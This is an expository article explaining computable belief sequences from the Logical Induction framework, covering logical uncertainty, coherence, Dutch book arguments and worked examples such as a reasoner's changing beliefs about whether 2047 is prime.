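# Computable belief sequences: modelling how a bounded reasoner's beliefs about logic change over time

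## Why does ordinary probability leave no room for doubt about logic?

A computable belief sequence is a mathematical model of someone whose opinions about logic and mathematics change as she thinks. Each day, the same program writes out a list of sentences with a probability beside each. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term as part of an account of how to hold sensible beliefs about mathematical claims that one has not yet proved or refuted. Probability theory in its ordinary form can't provide such an account because it leaves no room for doubt about logic, a problem that statisticians and philosophers have known about since at least 1950.

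Mathematicians are often uncertain about mathematical claims. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs lie just two apart, but they could not say by how much. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives an example where people can name a probability. Asked for the 10^100th digit of π, most would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of π occur equally often. Number theorists also put the chance that a large number N is prime at about 1/ln N before they try any divisions, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100.

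### The coin and the digit

An engineer may know exactly what program a computer runs and still not know its output, for two different reasons. The program's input may depend on a coin toss she did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, and she has never calculated that digit. Garrabrant and colleagues use these two cases to separate empirical from logical uncertainty. The engineer has to look to find out how the coin landed, but she could calculate the digit from the definition of π, which she already knows. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, so thinking alone could remove it.

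She might well offer even odds in both cases. She can use Bayes' theorem to revise her odds on the coin when observations come in. Her odds on the digit should also change as she calculates, even though there are no observations.

### Sentences, theories and worlds

In logic, a *sentence* is a formula of a fixed formal language with no variable left open, treated simply as a string of symbols. "1+1=2" and "for every x, x+0=x" are sentences, but "x>3" is not, because its truth depends on x.

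A *theory*, usually written Γ, is a set of axioms. A proof from Γ is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a theorem is a sentence that has a proof. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, which describes the counting numbers using 0 and an operation S, "the next number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms are x+0=x and x+Sy=S(x+y). They give S0+S0 = S(S0+0) = SS0, so "1+1=2" is a theorem. Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ for "φ has a proof from Γ", and they call φ refutable when its negation ¬φ has a proof. Some sentences are neither provable nor refutable. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that, if the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the counting numbers, one such sentence is the arithmetical sentence expressing that Peano arithmetic is free of contradiction.

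A function is *computable* if some program, given any input, eventually halts with the right output. For example, the function d that takes n to the nth digit of π is computable. Peano arithmetic can express claims about such functions, and whenever a computation ends in a certain value, it can prove this by, in effect, writing out the steps. It therefore either proves or refutes the sentence "d(87653)=7". Writing that sentence, however, takes only the definition of d. Logical uncertainty arises because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner can state a claim about a function's value without evaluating the function.

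Finally, a *world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues allow inconsistent assignments, such as one that makes "1+1=2" and "1+1≠2" both true, although most logicians reserve the word for consistent ones. They allow them because finding out that an assignment contradicts itself takes work, and a reasoner who has not done that work cannot yet rule the assignment out.

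### Probability over events and over sentences

Textbook probability starts with a set of possible outcomes, exactly one of which is the actual one. Events are sets of these outcomes, and they form a collection called an algebra. The algebra includes the whole set of outcomes, as well as the complements and unions of any events in it. A measure assigns each event a probability between 0 and 1. The whole set gets 1, and when events share no outcomes, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities. For a single coin toss, the outcomes are heads and tails, and the algebra has four events: heads, tails, heads-or-tails and the empty event. If the coin is fair, their probabilities are 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 0. Whoever builds the model fixes the outcomes and the algebra in advance, so learning means discarding outcomes and rescaling the remaining probabilities.

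In ordinary probability, the event "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" must be the set of outcomes in which that digit is a 7. But π has the same digits in every outcome, so the set contains either all the outcomes or none, and the probability is 1 or 0. One could invent ten outcomes, one for each possible digit, and give each a probability of 1/10. Nine of them would be impossible, though, and the problem returns once the model also has to include the arithmetic that makes them impossible.

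There is also a version that attaches probabilities to sentences directly. Garrabrant and colleagues trace it through Jerzy Łoś to Haim Gaifman, who in 1964 formalised the standard they call coherence. Let P be a function from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1. It is coherent relative to Γ when, for all sentences φ and ψ,

- if Γ ⊢ φ, then P(φ) = 1;
- if Γ ⊢ ¬φ, then P(φ) = 0;
- if Γ ⊢ ¬(φ ∧ ψ), then P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

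Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". Under these conditions, theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probability that at least one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. Gaifman showed that any P meeting them corresponds to an ordinary probability measure over the worlds consistent with Γ, with P(φ) equal to the total probability of the worlds in which φ is true.

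Yuan explains that a coherent reasoner whose theory is Peano arithmetic can still be unsure which of the many structures satisfying the axioms is the real series of counting numbers. The reasoner can therefore give a probability between 0 and 1 to a sentence the axioms leave open, such as the one stating that they are consistent. If she later comes to believe that sentence, she conditions on it and drops the structures in which it is false. But the structures all agree on whatever the axioms settle, including every digit of π, so she can't be unsure about those digits.

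### How certainty spreads from 1+1=2 to every theorem

Gaifman's first condition assigns probability 1 to every theorem. Removing it would not make room for doubt, because the rule for implications leads to the same certainty.

Suppose that A provably implies B. Then A and ¬B are incompatible, so P(A ∨ ¬B) = P(A) + P(¬B), and this sum cannot exceed 1. Exactly one of B and ¬B must hold, so P(¬B) = 1 − P(B). Substituting gives P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, so P(A) ≤ P(B). A claim is therefore never more probable than anything it provably implies. For example, nobody should think it more likely that Ann owns a spaniel than that she owns a dog.

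Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem, and so is "if 1+1=2, then φ", because a theorem follows from any premise. The rule then gives P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ), so the reasoner must be at least as sure of a digit she has never calculated as she is that 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same steps apply to ¬φ, and P(φ) must be 0. In either case, she cannot assign φ the sensible probability of 1/10.

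Any two theorems imply each other, so the implication rule alone requires a reasoner to give both the same probability. Being less than certain about simple arithmetic therefore doesn't allow more doubt about harder theorems. A reasoner who gave "1+1=2" a probability of 99.9 per cent would have to give every other theorem 99.9 per cent too, however obscure.

Yuan lists another set of axioms for coherence that does not mention theorems. A trivially true sentence has probability 1; equivalent sentences have equal probabilities; and P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ). The second axiom still gives every theorem probability 1, because every theorem is equivalent, given the theory, to a trivially true sentence. "Equivalent" here covers every equivalence that has a proof, whether or not the reasoner or anyone else has found it.

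Philosophers call this condition *logical omniscience*, and it leaves the reasoner with nothing to learn from a calculation. Conditioning on a sentence that already has probability 1 changes no other probability. Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* discusses the problem this creates in the philosophy of science. On the usual Bayesian account, evidence E supports a theory T when P(T given E) is greater than P(T). Astronomers knew about the anomalous advance in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein had a theory that explained it. For them P(E) was already 1, so P(T given E) equalled P(T) and the anomaly could not support Einstein's theory, which seems plainly false. Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980. Daniel Garber and Richard Jeffrey replied in 1983 that the physicists did learn something new when they learned that the theory accounts for the anomaly. That is a logical fact,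 so the reply works only for a reasoner who is not logically omniscient. Eells thought the idea sound but objected to how Garber and Jeffrey developed it. He also called it "very unrealistic" to suppose that any scientist's beliefs track all the logical facts.

In the discussion beneath Yuan's post, the philosopher of mathematics David Corfield worked through a small numerical example. Someone derives a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50 per cent sure of it. A friend mentions that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. The person already knew the area of a ring, but not that the formula reproduces it. A correct formula is bound to pass this check, and Corfield puts the chance that the formula is wrong and passes anyway at 10 per cent. The probability of passing was therefore 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and confidence in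 the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, about 83 per cent. This is a standard use of Bayes' theorem, but ordinary probability forbids it here because whether the formula gives the ring's area at height zero is a matter of algebra, and a coherent reasoner must assign that a probability of 1 or 0.

### The bookie who has done the calculation

The best-known defence of coherence is an argument about betting that goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It assumes that a reasoner who gives φ probability p is willing to buy or sell, for p dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if φ is true. A *Dutch book* is a set of such bets on which the reasoner loses money however things turn out.

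Suppose someone prices a $1 ticket on "rain tomorrow" at 60 cents and a $1 ticket on "no rain tomorrow" also at 60 cents. A bookie sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If her prices had added up to 80 cents, the bookie would have bought both tickets from her and made the same 20 cents. A bookie can guarantee a profit in a similar way from anyone whose prices break any other law of probability, but not from someone whose prices obey them all. The conclusion of the argument is that a rational person's degrees of belief are coherent, meaning that they obey these laws.

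The same test gives an odd result for π. Suppose the reasoner prices the ticket on "the 87,653rd digit is a 7" at 10 cents, and the bookie has computed the digit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys the ticket and gains 90 cents. If it isn't, the bookie sells the ticket and keeps the 10 cents. The reasoner doesn't come out ahead in any consistent world, so by de Finetti's definition she has accepted a Dutch book. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) opens with the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that the theory requires someone betting on a remote digit of π to compute it, even when the computation costs more than the prize. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) restates Eells's more general point that a bookie can guarantee a win by knowing just one logical fact that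 the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe. Hacking and Eells both called for a weaker test.

The two bookies make their money in different ways, and this seems to me the heart of the objection.

The weather bookie can profit from two conflicting prices without any opinion about the weather, whereas the π bookie profits by knowing the digit. A bookie who had peeked at a coin could likewise take money from anyone offering even odds, and nobody would call that person irrational. De Finetti's definition doesn't distinguish the two cases because it counts only consistent worlds as possible, and the digit is the same in all of them.

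Some philosophers accept the verdict and defend omniscience as an ideal that real people fall short of. But this ideal gives people little help. Prices of 10 cents and 60 cents on the digit both fail the test, and the test cannot rank them, even though 10 cents is obviously the better price for someone who cannot do the calculation.

### What Good, Savage and Hacking asked for

Garrabrant and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good with recognising the problem by 1950. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet. One might want such a standard to cover claims about a program, prg, that takes a long time to run. The claims "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" exclude each other, so a reasoner who notices this should give them probabilities that add up to no more than 1, even though she cannot yet say which, if either, is true.

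In 1967, Savage wanted to extend probability theory to account for the effort of thinking. Garrabrant and colleagues also trace to him the idea that a reasoner with no better information should rely on frequencies, and so assign a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit of π being 7.

Hacking proposed applying the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the absurdity about 1+1=2. Garrabrant and colleagues object that it leaves open which probabilities to assign before there is a proof. Someone who is almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9 is reasoning badly, even if she has respected every implication she has proved. Mathematicians form many of their opinions before there is a proof. Corfield quotes the topologist John Morgan, who recalled that experts had no common view on the Poincaré conjecture until William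 Thurston made it part of a much broader conjecture. Evidence for the broader conjecture, with no direct bearing on the Poincaré conjecture, then persuaded them that both were true.

Good, Hacking and Eells also discussed requiring that the method for assigning probabilities be computable. Full coherence does not meet this requirement. In *Logical Induction*, a Cambridge talk on the 2016 paper, Garriga Alonso (2018) noted that no computable agent can in general give probability 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the false ones. A short argument shows that no computable method can satisfy even Gaifman's conditions, which leave some freedom in assigning probabilities to undecided sentences.

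Suppose a program could compute a rational number P(φ) for every sentence φ, coherently relative to Peano arithmetic. Then one could write a second program, q, that computes the probability of the sentence "q outputs 1" and outputs 0 if that probability is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. (The recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own code.) Since q always halts, Peano arithmetic proves what its output is. If q outputs 1, then "q outputs 1" is a theorem and has probability 1, so q should have output 0. If q outputs 0, the sentence is refutable and has probability 0, so q should have output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such P exists.

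Any probabilities that a program can finish computing are therefore incoherent somewhere, so we can only ask that they improve. A reasoner can always learn more logical facts by thinking longer, so the improvement never ends. Even this weaker demand rules out some attractive proposals. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a probability distribution over sentences that Garrabrant and colleagues describe as "quite desirable", but in the same year Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate it.

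## What is a computable belief sequence?

No program can compute fully coherent probabilities, so a reasoner will always have some opinions to correct. A model of her beliefs therefore has to record a series of opinions, including those that need correcting. Garrabrant and colleagues define such a record in five short definitions.

### From valuations to belief sequences

Let 𝒮 be the set of all sentences of a fixed formal language. A *valuation* is any function that gives each sentence in 𝒮 a number from 0 to 1. The numbers don't have to be consistent with each other or related to the truth. For instance, the function that gives every sentence the value 1/√2 is a valuation. So is any world, with true written as 1 and false as 0.

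A *pricing* is a computable valuation whose values are all rational numbers, meaning fractions of whole numbers. For example, the valuation that gives every sentence the value 1/2 is a pricing. Giving every sentence the value 1/√2 is not a pricing because 1/√2 is irrational. The valuation that gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one has rational values, but it isn't a pricing because no program can compute it.

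The name "pricing" comes from betting. If a pricing ℙ has ℙ(φ) = 0.75, then anyone may buy or sell, for 75 cents, a share that is worth a dollar if φ is true. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which, on a single day, "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes costs 98 cents. The first two prices add up to 95 cents rather than a dollar, and the conjecture costs more than "1+1=2", but the definition of a pricing permits both.

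A *market* is an infinite sequence of pricings ℙ₁, ℙ₂, ℙ₃ and so on, one for each day, and the sequence as a whole has to be computable. Prices may change from one day to the next, but they don't have to. In one market that Garrabrant and colleagues consider, "1+1=2" costs 50 cents every day.

A *belief state* describes a reasoner's beliefs on a single day. It is a pricing with finite support, where the support of a valuation is the set of sentences to which it gives a nonzero value. The pricing that gives every sentence 1/2 is therefore not a belief state. A belief state can be written as a finite list of pairs (φ, p) in which no sentence appears twice, and any sentence missing from the list has probability 0. The list must be finite to separate what the reasoner already believes from what she could still work out.

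A *computable belief sequence* is a computable sequence of belief states. It is a market in which the reasoner can write out each day's prices in full. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the sequence as a reasoner's explicit beliefs about logic "as they are refined over time", but the definition doesn't require the beliefs to improve.

Garrabrant and colleagues define markets as well as belief sequences because they prove their results about good reasoning for markets in general, and then construct a particular market that has finite support every day. In their shorter 2017 paper, they blur the distinction by defining only pricings and markets, and by describing a pricing as a list of pairs with 0 for everything unlisted. That description fits belief states but not all pricings, since a pricing that gives every sentence 1/2 would need an infinite list. The main theorem of the 2017 paper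 still uses the phrase "computable belief sequence", so readers need the 2016 definition.

### The spreadsheet

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a computable belief sequence as a spreadsheet with one row for each sentence and one column for each day. The cell in row φ and column n holds ℙₙ(φ), the probability of φ on day n. The rows need a fixed order. Since every sentence is a finite string of symbols, a program can list them all from shortest to longest, with strings of the same length in alphabetical order. The spreadsheet has infinitely many rows and columns, but each column has only finitely many nonzero cells.

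The reasoner fills in column n on day n. She will often start from the previous column, correct some of the numbers and add new sentences. She may also use a computer. For example, if she notices that a sentence of the form "1+1+…+1 is even" is true exactly when it has an even number of ones, she can program her computer to write 1 in as many of the true rows as it can reach before the day's resources run out.

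Each column of the spreadsheet shows all her beliefs on one day, and each row shows how her belief in one sentence changes over time. To find out whether she has spotted a pattern, Garrabrant and colleagues read the spreadsheet diagonally. Let φₙ be the sentence "1+1+…+1 is even" with 2n ones, so that every φₙ is true. The diagonal contains the entries for φ₁ on day 1, φ₂ on day 2, φ₃ on day 3, and so on. If these numbers approach 1, she is coming to believe each new case by the day it comes up, even though the cases keep getting longer. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that checking one new case a day is arbitrary, and one could just as well check two.

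### Five days of thinking about 2047

Suppose a reasoner wonders whether 2047 is prime, because it equals 2¹¹ − 1 and several smaller numbers of this form, such as 7, 31 and 127, are prime. She rounds all her probabilities to one decimal place. The table shows the start of her spreadsheet, where a dash means she left the sentence off that day's list.

| Sentence | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
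|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2047 is prime | – | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2047 is not prime | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | – | – | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On day 1 her list has a single pair, ("1+1=2", 1).

On day 2 she adds "2047 is prime" and its negation. She hasn't tried any divisions yet, so she starts from the number theorists' estimate of 1/ln N. For 2047 this is 0.13, which she rounds to 0.1, and she gives the negation 0.9.

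On day 3 she tries dividing 2047 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and none of them divides it exactly. Only 48 in every 210 whole numbers, or about 23 per cent, are divisible by none of the four, and these include every prime above 7. The chance that 2047 is prime therefore rises to about 0.13/0.23, or 0.57. She enters 0.6 and 0.4, and adds Goldbach's conjecture at 0.9.

On day 4 she tries 11 and 13, which don't divide 2047 either. The chance that 2047 is prime is now about 0.68, so the two cells should read 0.7 and 0.3. But she updates the sheet from the bottom up and runs out of time just after changing the negation to 0.3. "2047 is prime" keeps its old value of 0.6, so the probabilities of φ and ¬φ add to 0.9.

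On day 5 she tries 17, 19 and 23, and finds that 23 × 89 = 2047. She enters 0 for "2047 is prime" and 1 for its negation.

The reasoner's beliefs on day 4 break a law of probability, so a bookie could make a Dutch book against her. Her list for that day is still a belief state, because it is finite and all its values are rational numbers between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the requirement that two values add up to 1 as a constraint that a given day's prices may or may not satisfy. The definition of a belief state doesn't require her to satisfy it on any day.

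### Leaving a sentence out

On day 5 the reasoner could write the pair ("2047 is prime", 0) on her list or delete the sentence. Either way, the sentence has probability 0. A belief state is a function from sentences to numbers, and the list is only a way of writing that function down, so both lists describe the same belief state. Similarly, replacing every dash in the table with a 0 would not change her beliefs.

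This means that a probability of 0 can represent either disbelief or never having considered the sentence. "2047 is prime" has probability 0 on day 1, when she has never thought about 2047, and again on day 5, when she has found a factor. The row below shows the difference, because the negation has probability 0 on day 1 and probability 1 on day 5. A zero in a belief state therefore represents disbelief only when the negation has a high probability.

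An unconsidered sentence starts at probability 0. Conditioning with Bayes' theorem could never raise it from there, but a belief sequence doesn't have to change by conditioning. The reasoner moved "2047 is not prime" from 0 to 0.9 overnight just by writing a different number in the next column. Starting at 0 is awkward if we read her probabilities as prices, because she then gives away shares in every sentence she hasn't considered, including infinitely many theorems.

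### One program for every column

Any single column is trivially computable, since a program can store the finite list and print it. This holds even when nobody knows what should be on the list. For example, a list might contain only Goldbach's conjecture, with probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. One short program prints the conjecture with a 1, and another prints it with a 0. The list is computable because one of these programs prints it correctly, whether or not we can tell which.

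The same goes for five columns, or a million, because a program can store them all. Whether the reasoner's belief sequence is computable therefore depends on how the table above continues. If she repeats her day 5 list for ever, a program can store the five lists and print the last one for every later day, so her belief sequence is computable.

No program can store infinitely many lists, so an infinite belief sequence is computable only if a single program can take any n, output the nth list, and halt. Suppose the column for day n lists the first n sentences of arithmetic in the spreadsheet's order, each with its correct truth value. Every sentence would eventually appear, so a program that could print all these columns could settle any question in arithmetic. One could find the question's row number, k, run the program for day k, and read off the answer. No program can settle every question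 in arithmetic, so this spreadsheet isn't a computable belief sequence, even though each column is computable because it is finite.

The program also has to print the whole list, which is a stronger requirement than computing any one cell on request. For example, suppose we number all computer programs, and column n gives probability 1 to the kth sentence if program n halts after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise. We can compute any cell by running program n for k steps. Each column is a belief state because a program halts at most once, so at most one cell in its column is nonzero. But no program can print all these columns as lists with the zeros left out. The nth list would be empty exactly when program n runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case.

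The requirement is otherwise lenient. The program may take a thousand years to compute the column for day 3, as long as it halts. It can always use earlier columns to build the next one, because it can recompute them, but it doesn't have to.

The program that computes the belief sequence takes only the day number as input, so the reasoner receives no outside information and uses no randomness. Everything she learns must come from the computation itself, which suits a model of logical uncertainty.

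### Three poor sequences

Some very bad reasoners meet these conditions. The simplest is one whose list of probabilities is empty every day. A program that ignores n and prints an empty list computes her sequence. She always gives probability 0 to every sentence, including both "1+1=2" and "1+1≠2". An occasional empty list would matter much less. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a sequence that meets their standard for good reasoning will still meet it if we set every probability on day 23 to 0.

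Another bad reasoner changes her mind every day. On odd days her list is empty, and on even days it contains only ("1+1=2", 1). Her row for "1+1=2" therefore alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, although she learns nothing new. Anyone could repeatedly take a share from her for nothing on an odd day and sell it back to her for a dollar the next day. Her belief sequence is still computable, because the program only has to check whether n is even.

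The third reasoner is a proof lister. On day n, her program checks whether each string of at most n characters is a proof in Peano arithmetic, and lists each theorem it finds with probability 1. Every other sentence has probability 0. The program always halts, because there are only finitely many such strings and checking a proof is mechanical. She never gives probability 1 to a sentence that has no proof, and she eventually gives it to every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar reasoner to show how easy it is to end up with probability 1 on all the provable sentences and no others.

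Her beliefs don't help anyone who wants an estimate before there is a proof. For example, there are ten sentences of the form "the 87,653rd digit of π is d", one for each digit d. Until her program reaches a proof of one of them, she assigns each a probability of 0, even though one must be true and 1/10 would be sensible. She then raises the probability of the proven sentence to 1.

Waiting doesn't help with the sentences that Peano arithmetic leaves open. If neither φ nor ¬φ has a proof, she gives both probability 0 for ever. But "φ or ¬φ" is a theorem, so from some day on she gives it probability 1. Her beliefs settle down, unlike those of the reasoner who alternates, but the values they settle on are incoherent, because the probabilities of φ and ¬φ should add up to the probability of "φ or ¬φ".

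The diagonal shows another weakness of the proof lister. Take again the sentences φₙ, "1+1+…+1 is even" with 2n ones. All of them are theorems, so each of these rows eventually reaches 1 and stays there. But any proof of φₙ contains φₙ itself, which is more than n characters long, and on day n the program has looked only at strings of up to n characters. The proof lister therefore gives φₙ probability 0 on day n, for every n, however many of the earlier sentences she has already seen proved. A reasoner who had noticed that an even number of ones always has an even sum would have given each φₙ probability 1 on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues call recognising such patterns well before the proofs are found "the real trick".

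All three fully meet the definition of a computable belief sequence. The definition fixes the format in which a reasoner records her beliefs, but it does not require those beliefs to be reasonable. In ordinary probability theory, by contrast, the definition of a probability measure excludes any function that breaks the addition law. For computable belief sequences, a separate condition determines which are reasonable, based on whether anyone can make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner.

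## Why must each day's beliefs be a finite list of rational numbers?

Anyone can read a finite list to see which opinions the reasoner has already formed, and a program can compare rational probabilities exactly. This format doesn't make the reasoner sensible.

### Counting the ones

Most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, and that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true. Garrabrant and colleagues then ask about a much longer sum, something like this:

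"1+1+1+1+1+1+1+1+1+1+1 is even"

The reader has to count the ones. There are eleven, so the sentence is false. She could see every symbol from the start and knew what an even number is, but she had no settled opinion until she counted.

Garrabrant and colleagues require a reasoner to list her beliefs explicitly, to separate what she already knows from what she could infer with more computing. The list contains the sentences she has already given a probability and leaves out all others, even those a short calculation would settle.

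A pricing with infinite support makes this distinction less clear. We can think of a pricing as a program that takes a sentence and returns its probability. Suppose that, for any sentence of the form "1+1+…+1 is even", the program counts the ones and returns 1 if their number is even and 0 if it is odd, and that it returns 0 for every other sentence. If these are the reasoner's beliefs on day 1, then she already believes infinitely many truths about long sums, although neither she nor the program has counted anything, because the program counts only when someone runs it on a sentence.

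The digits of π are a more extreme example. A program can answer any question of the form "is the nth digit of π a 7?" by computing the digit. Because the program always halts, it defines a pricing, and this pricing is correct even about the 10^100th digit, which no computer anyone could build would finish calculating. A reasoner with these beliefs is omniscient about the digits of π. A pricing can be omniscient about any class of questions that a program can settle, but not about the whole of arithmetic.

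Because each day's beliefs are a finite list of rational numbers, the program must finish calculating them by the time the list is complete. The calculation is finite, but its length isn't limited. For example, the program may put a million digits of π on the first day's list.

### Going through every possible belief state

A program can also go through all the finite lists of fractions. In round N, it lists every way of assigning the first N sentences fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators of at most N. Round 1 has one sentence and the values 0 and 1, which makes two belief states. Round 2 has two sentences and the values 0, 1/2 and 1, which makes nine. Round 3 has 125 and round 4 has 2,401. The numbers grow quickly, but each round is finite and every belief state appears in some round. For example, a list of probabilities in tenths whose last sentence is number 5,000 appears by round 5,000.

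A program can therefore find a belief state with some property by testing belief states in order until one passes. This works as long as a suitable belief state exists and each test finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues use this kind of search to construct a reasonable belief sequence.

No program can go through all the pricings in the same way. Suppose one could. Define a new pricing that gives the kth sentence probability 1 if the kth pricing the program produces gives it less than 1/2, and probability 0 otherwise. The new pricing is computable and its values are rational, but it disagrees with the kth pricing about the kth sentence for every k, so the program never produces it. The difficulty is in picking out the programs that return a probability for every sentence. The number of pricings is not an obstacle, because every pricing has a program and it is easy to list all programs.

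Lists are also easy to compare. A program can tell whether a reasoner's beliefs changed overnight by checking one day's list against the next, entry by entry. Pricings in general can't always be compared this way, because two of them might agree on the first billion sentences and differ on a later one. Suppose one pricing gives every sentence 0, and another gives the kth sentence 1 if some fixed program halts after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise. The two pricings are equal exactly when the program runs for ever. A general test for whether two pricings are equal would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do.

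### Why fractions?

A fraction is a pair of whole numbers, so it fits in a finite space. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild contrasts fractions with real numbers such as π, whose decimal digits never end. Mathematicians still call π computable because a program can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. In general, a real number r is computable if a single program, given any n, outputs a fraction that differs from r by at most 2⁻ⁿ.

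The reasoner could include irrational probabilities, such as 1/√2, in a finite list by writing a short program for approximating each one next to its sentence. But comparing two probabilities stored this way can be difficult.

Comparing fractions takes one step of arithmetic. For instance, 3/7 is larger than 5/12 because 3 × 12 is larger than 5 × 7. With computable real numbers, a program can only compare approximations. Close enough approximations will eventually show which number is larger if the two differ, but if they are equal, the program can keep improving the approximations forever without ruling out a smaller difference.

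No algorithm can tell, for every computable number, whether it equals 0. Given a program, let r be 2⁻ᵏ if the program halts after exactly k steps and 0 if it never halts. If it halts after ten steps, for example, r is 1/1024. The number r is computable because we can approximate it to within 2⁻ⁿ by running the program for n steps. If the program halts at step k, output 2⁻ᵏ. If it is still running after n steps, output 0, which is wrong by less than 2⁻ⁿ. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a number equals 0 could also tell whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

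Suppose the reasoner gives φ probability 1/2 and ¬φ probability 1/2 + r, where r is a computable real number. The two add up to 1 only if r is 0, and no general method can decide whether it is, so we can't always check even this simple law of probability. With rational numbers we can check it by arithmetic. For example, the 0.6 and 0.3 she wrote on day 4 add up to 0.9.

Exact values also help when the reasoner has beliefs about her own beliefs. Logicians who study belief often add a special symbol for "she believes that". Garrabrant and colleagues don't need one, because a claim about the reasoner's beliefs is an ordinary mathematical claim about what a program outputs. If the program prints the fraction 3/5 beside a sentence, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does. But the program used to define r might run for ever without Peano arithmetic being able to prove that it does, and then "r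 = 0" would be true but unprovable. If the reasoner gave a sentence probability r, her probability could therefore be 0 without Peano arithmetic being able to prove it.

The reasoner loses little by giving up irrational numbers. If 1/√2 seems right to her, she can write 0.7 one day, 0.71 the next and 0.707 the day after. Restricting her to rational numbers doesn't make the model more realistic, though. Lopez-Wild mentions a common complaint against precise probabilities, that nobody has a principled reason to put the chance of rain at 60 per cent rather than 63.45 per cent. The complaint applies to rational numbers too, since both of these are rational and both are more precise than most people's opinions about the weather.

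Lopez-Wild also models limited reasoners with programs, but allows their probabilities to be any computable real numbers. A machine that writes out such a belief may run forever, and its output is correct only in the limit. This suits Lopez-Wild's question of whether a computable reasoner can obey the laws of probability at all, but it suits a daily record of beliefs less well, because the reasoner has to finish writing today's beliefs before she starts on tomorrow's.

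### Where does the list end?

The program must print each day's list in full. This rules out a spreadsheet with infinitely many columns in which the entry in row k and column n is 1 if the nth program halts after exactly k steps, and 0 otherwise.

Allowing some zeros on the lists doesn't help. Suppose a program printed, for each n, a finite list that included every nonzero cell. The nth program halts if its list contains a 1 and runs forever otherwise, so we could solve the halting problem by searching the lists.

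Printing only a row number below which column n is all zeros would be just as hard. Given this number, we could run the nth program for that many steps, and if it was still running, we would know that it never halts. Conversely, someone who can compute every cell and has such a row number for each day can always print the list. She computes the cells down to that row and keeps the ones that aren't 0, which she can always identify because the values are fractions. So a list provides the value of every cell and also a row below which they are all 0.

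Someone who can only look up the value of one sentence at a time may read a million zeros without learning whether the reasoner has no beliefs that day or has one further down. From a finite list, she can read everything the reasoner believes and still check any given sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues use this in their construction, where a program has to read off the support of a belief state, meaning the sentences with nonzero values.

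### Is 0 the right default?

Unlisted sentences get probability 0, so a reasoner who has never considered φ appears to reject both φ and ¬φ. A default of 1/2 seems more natural, because the probabilities of an unconsidered sentence and its negation would then add up to 1. It is also just as easy to write down, since she can end the list with "everything else: 1/2".

The advantage disappears when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose the reasoner has never considered any of the ten sentences about the 87,653rd digit of π. At a default of 1/2, a bookie can sell her all ten tickets for $5. One of them pays her a dollar, so she loses $4. At a default of 0, the bookie can take all ten tickets from her for nothing, and she loses $1 because she has to pay out on the winning one. The bookie doesn't need to know the digit in either case. The table gives her guaranteed loss for three defaults.

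| Default | A sentence and its negation | Ten possible digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 1/10 | $0.80 | $0 |
| 1/2 | $0 | $4.00 |

If exactly one of m sentences is true, the only safe default is 1/m, so no single default is safe for every m. But a default of 0 never costs the reasoner more than a dollar on any such set. A default of 1/2 would cost her $499 on the 1,000 possible values of three digits in a row.

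A more careful rule could treat each sentence that contains no "and", "or" or "not" outside its quantifiers as a separate coin toss, and give a whole sentence the fraction of heads-and-tails combinations that make it true. "φ and ψ" would get 1/4 if φ and ψ were two such sentences, and "φ or not φ" would get 1. But a sentence with twenty different parts has 1,048,576 combinations, so the default would again conceal a good deal of inference that nobody has done. The rule would still give each of the ten digits 1/2, because only arithmetic makes them incompatible.

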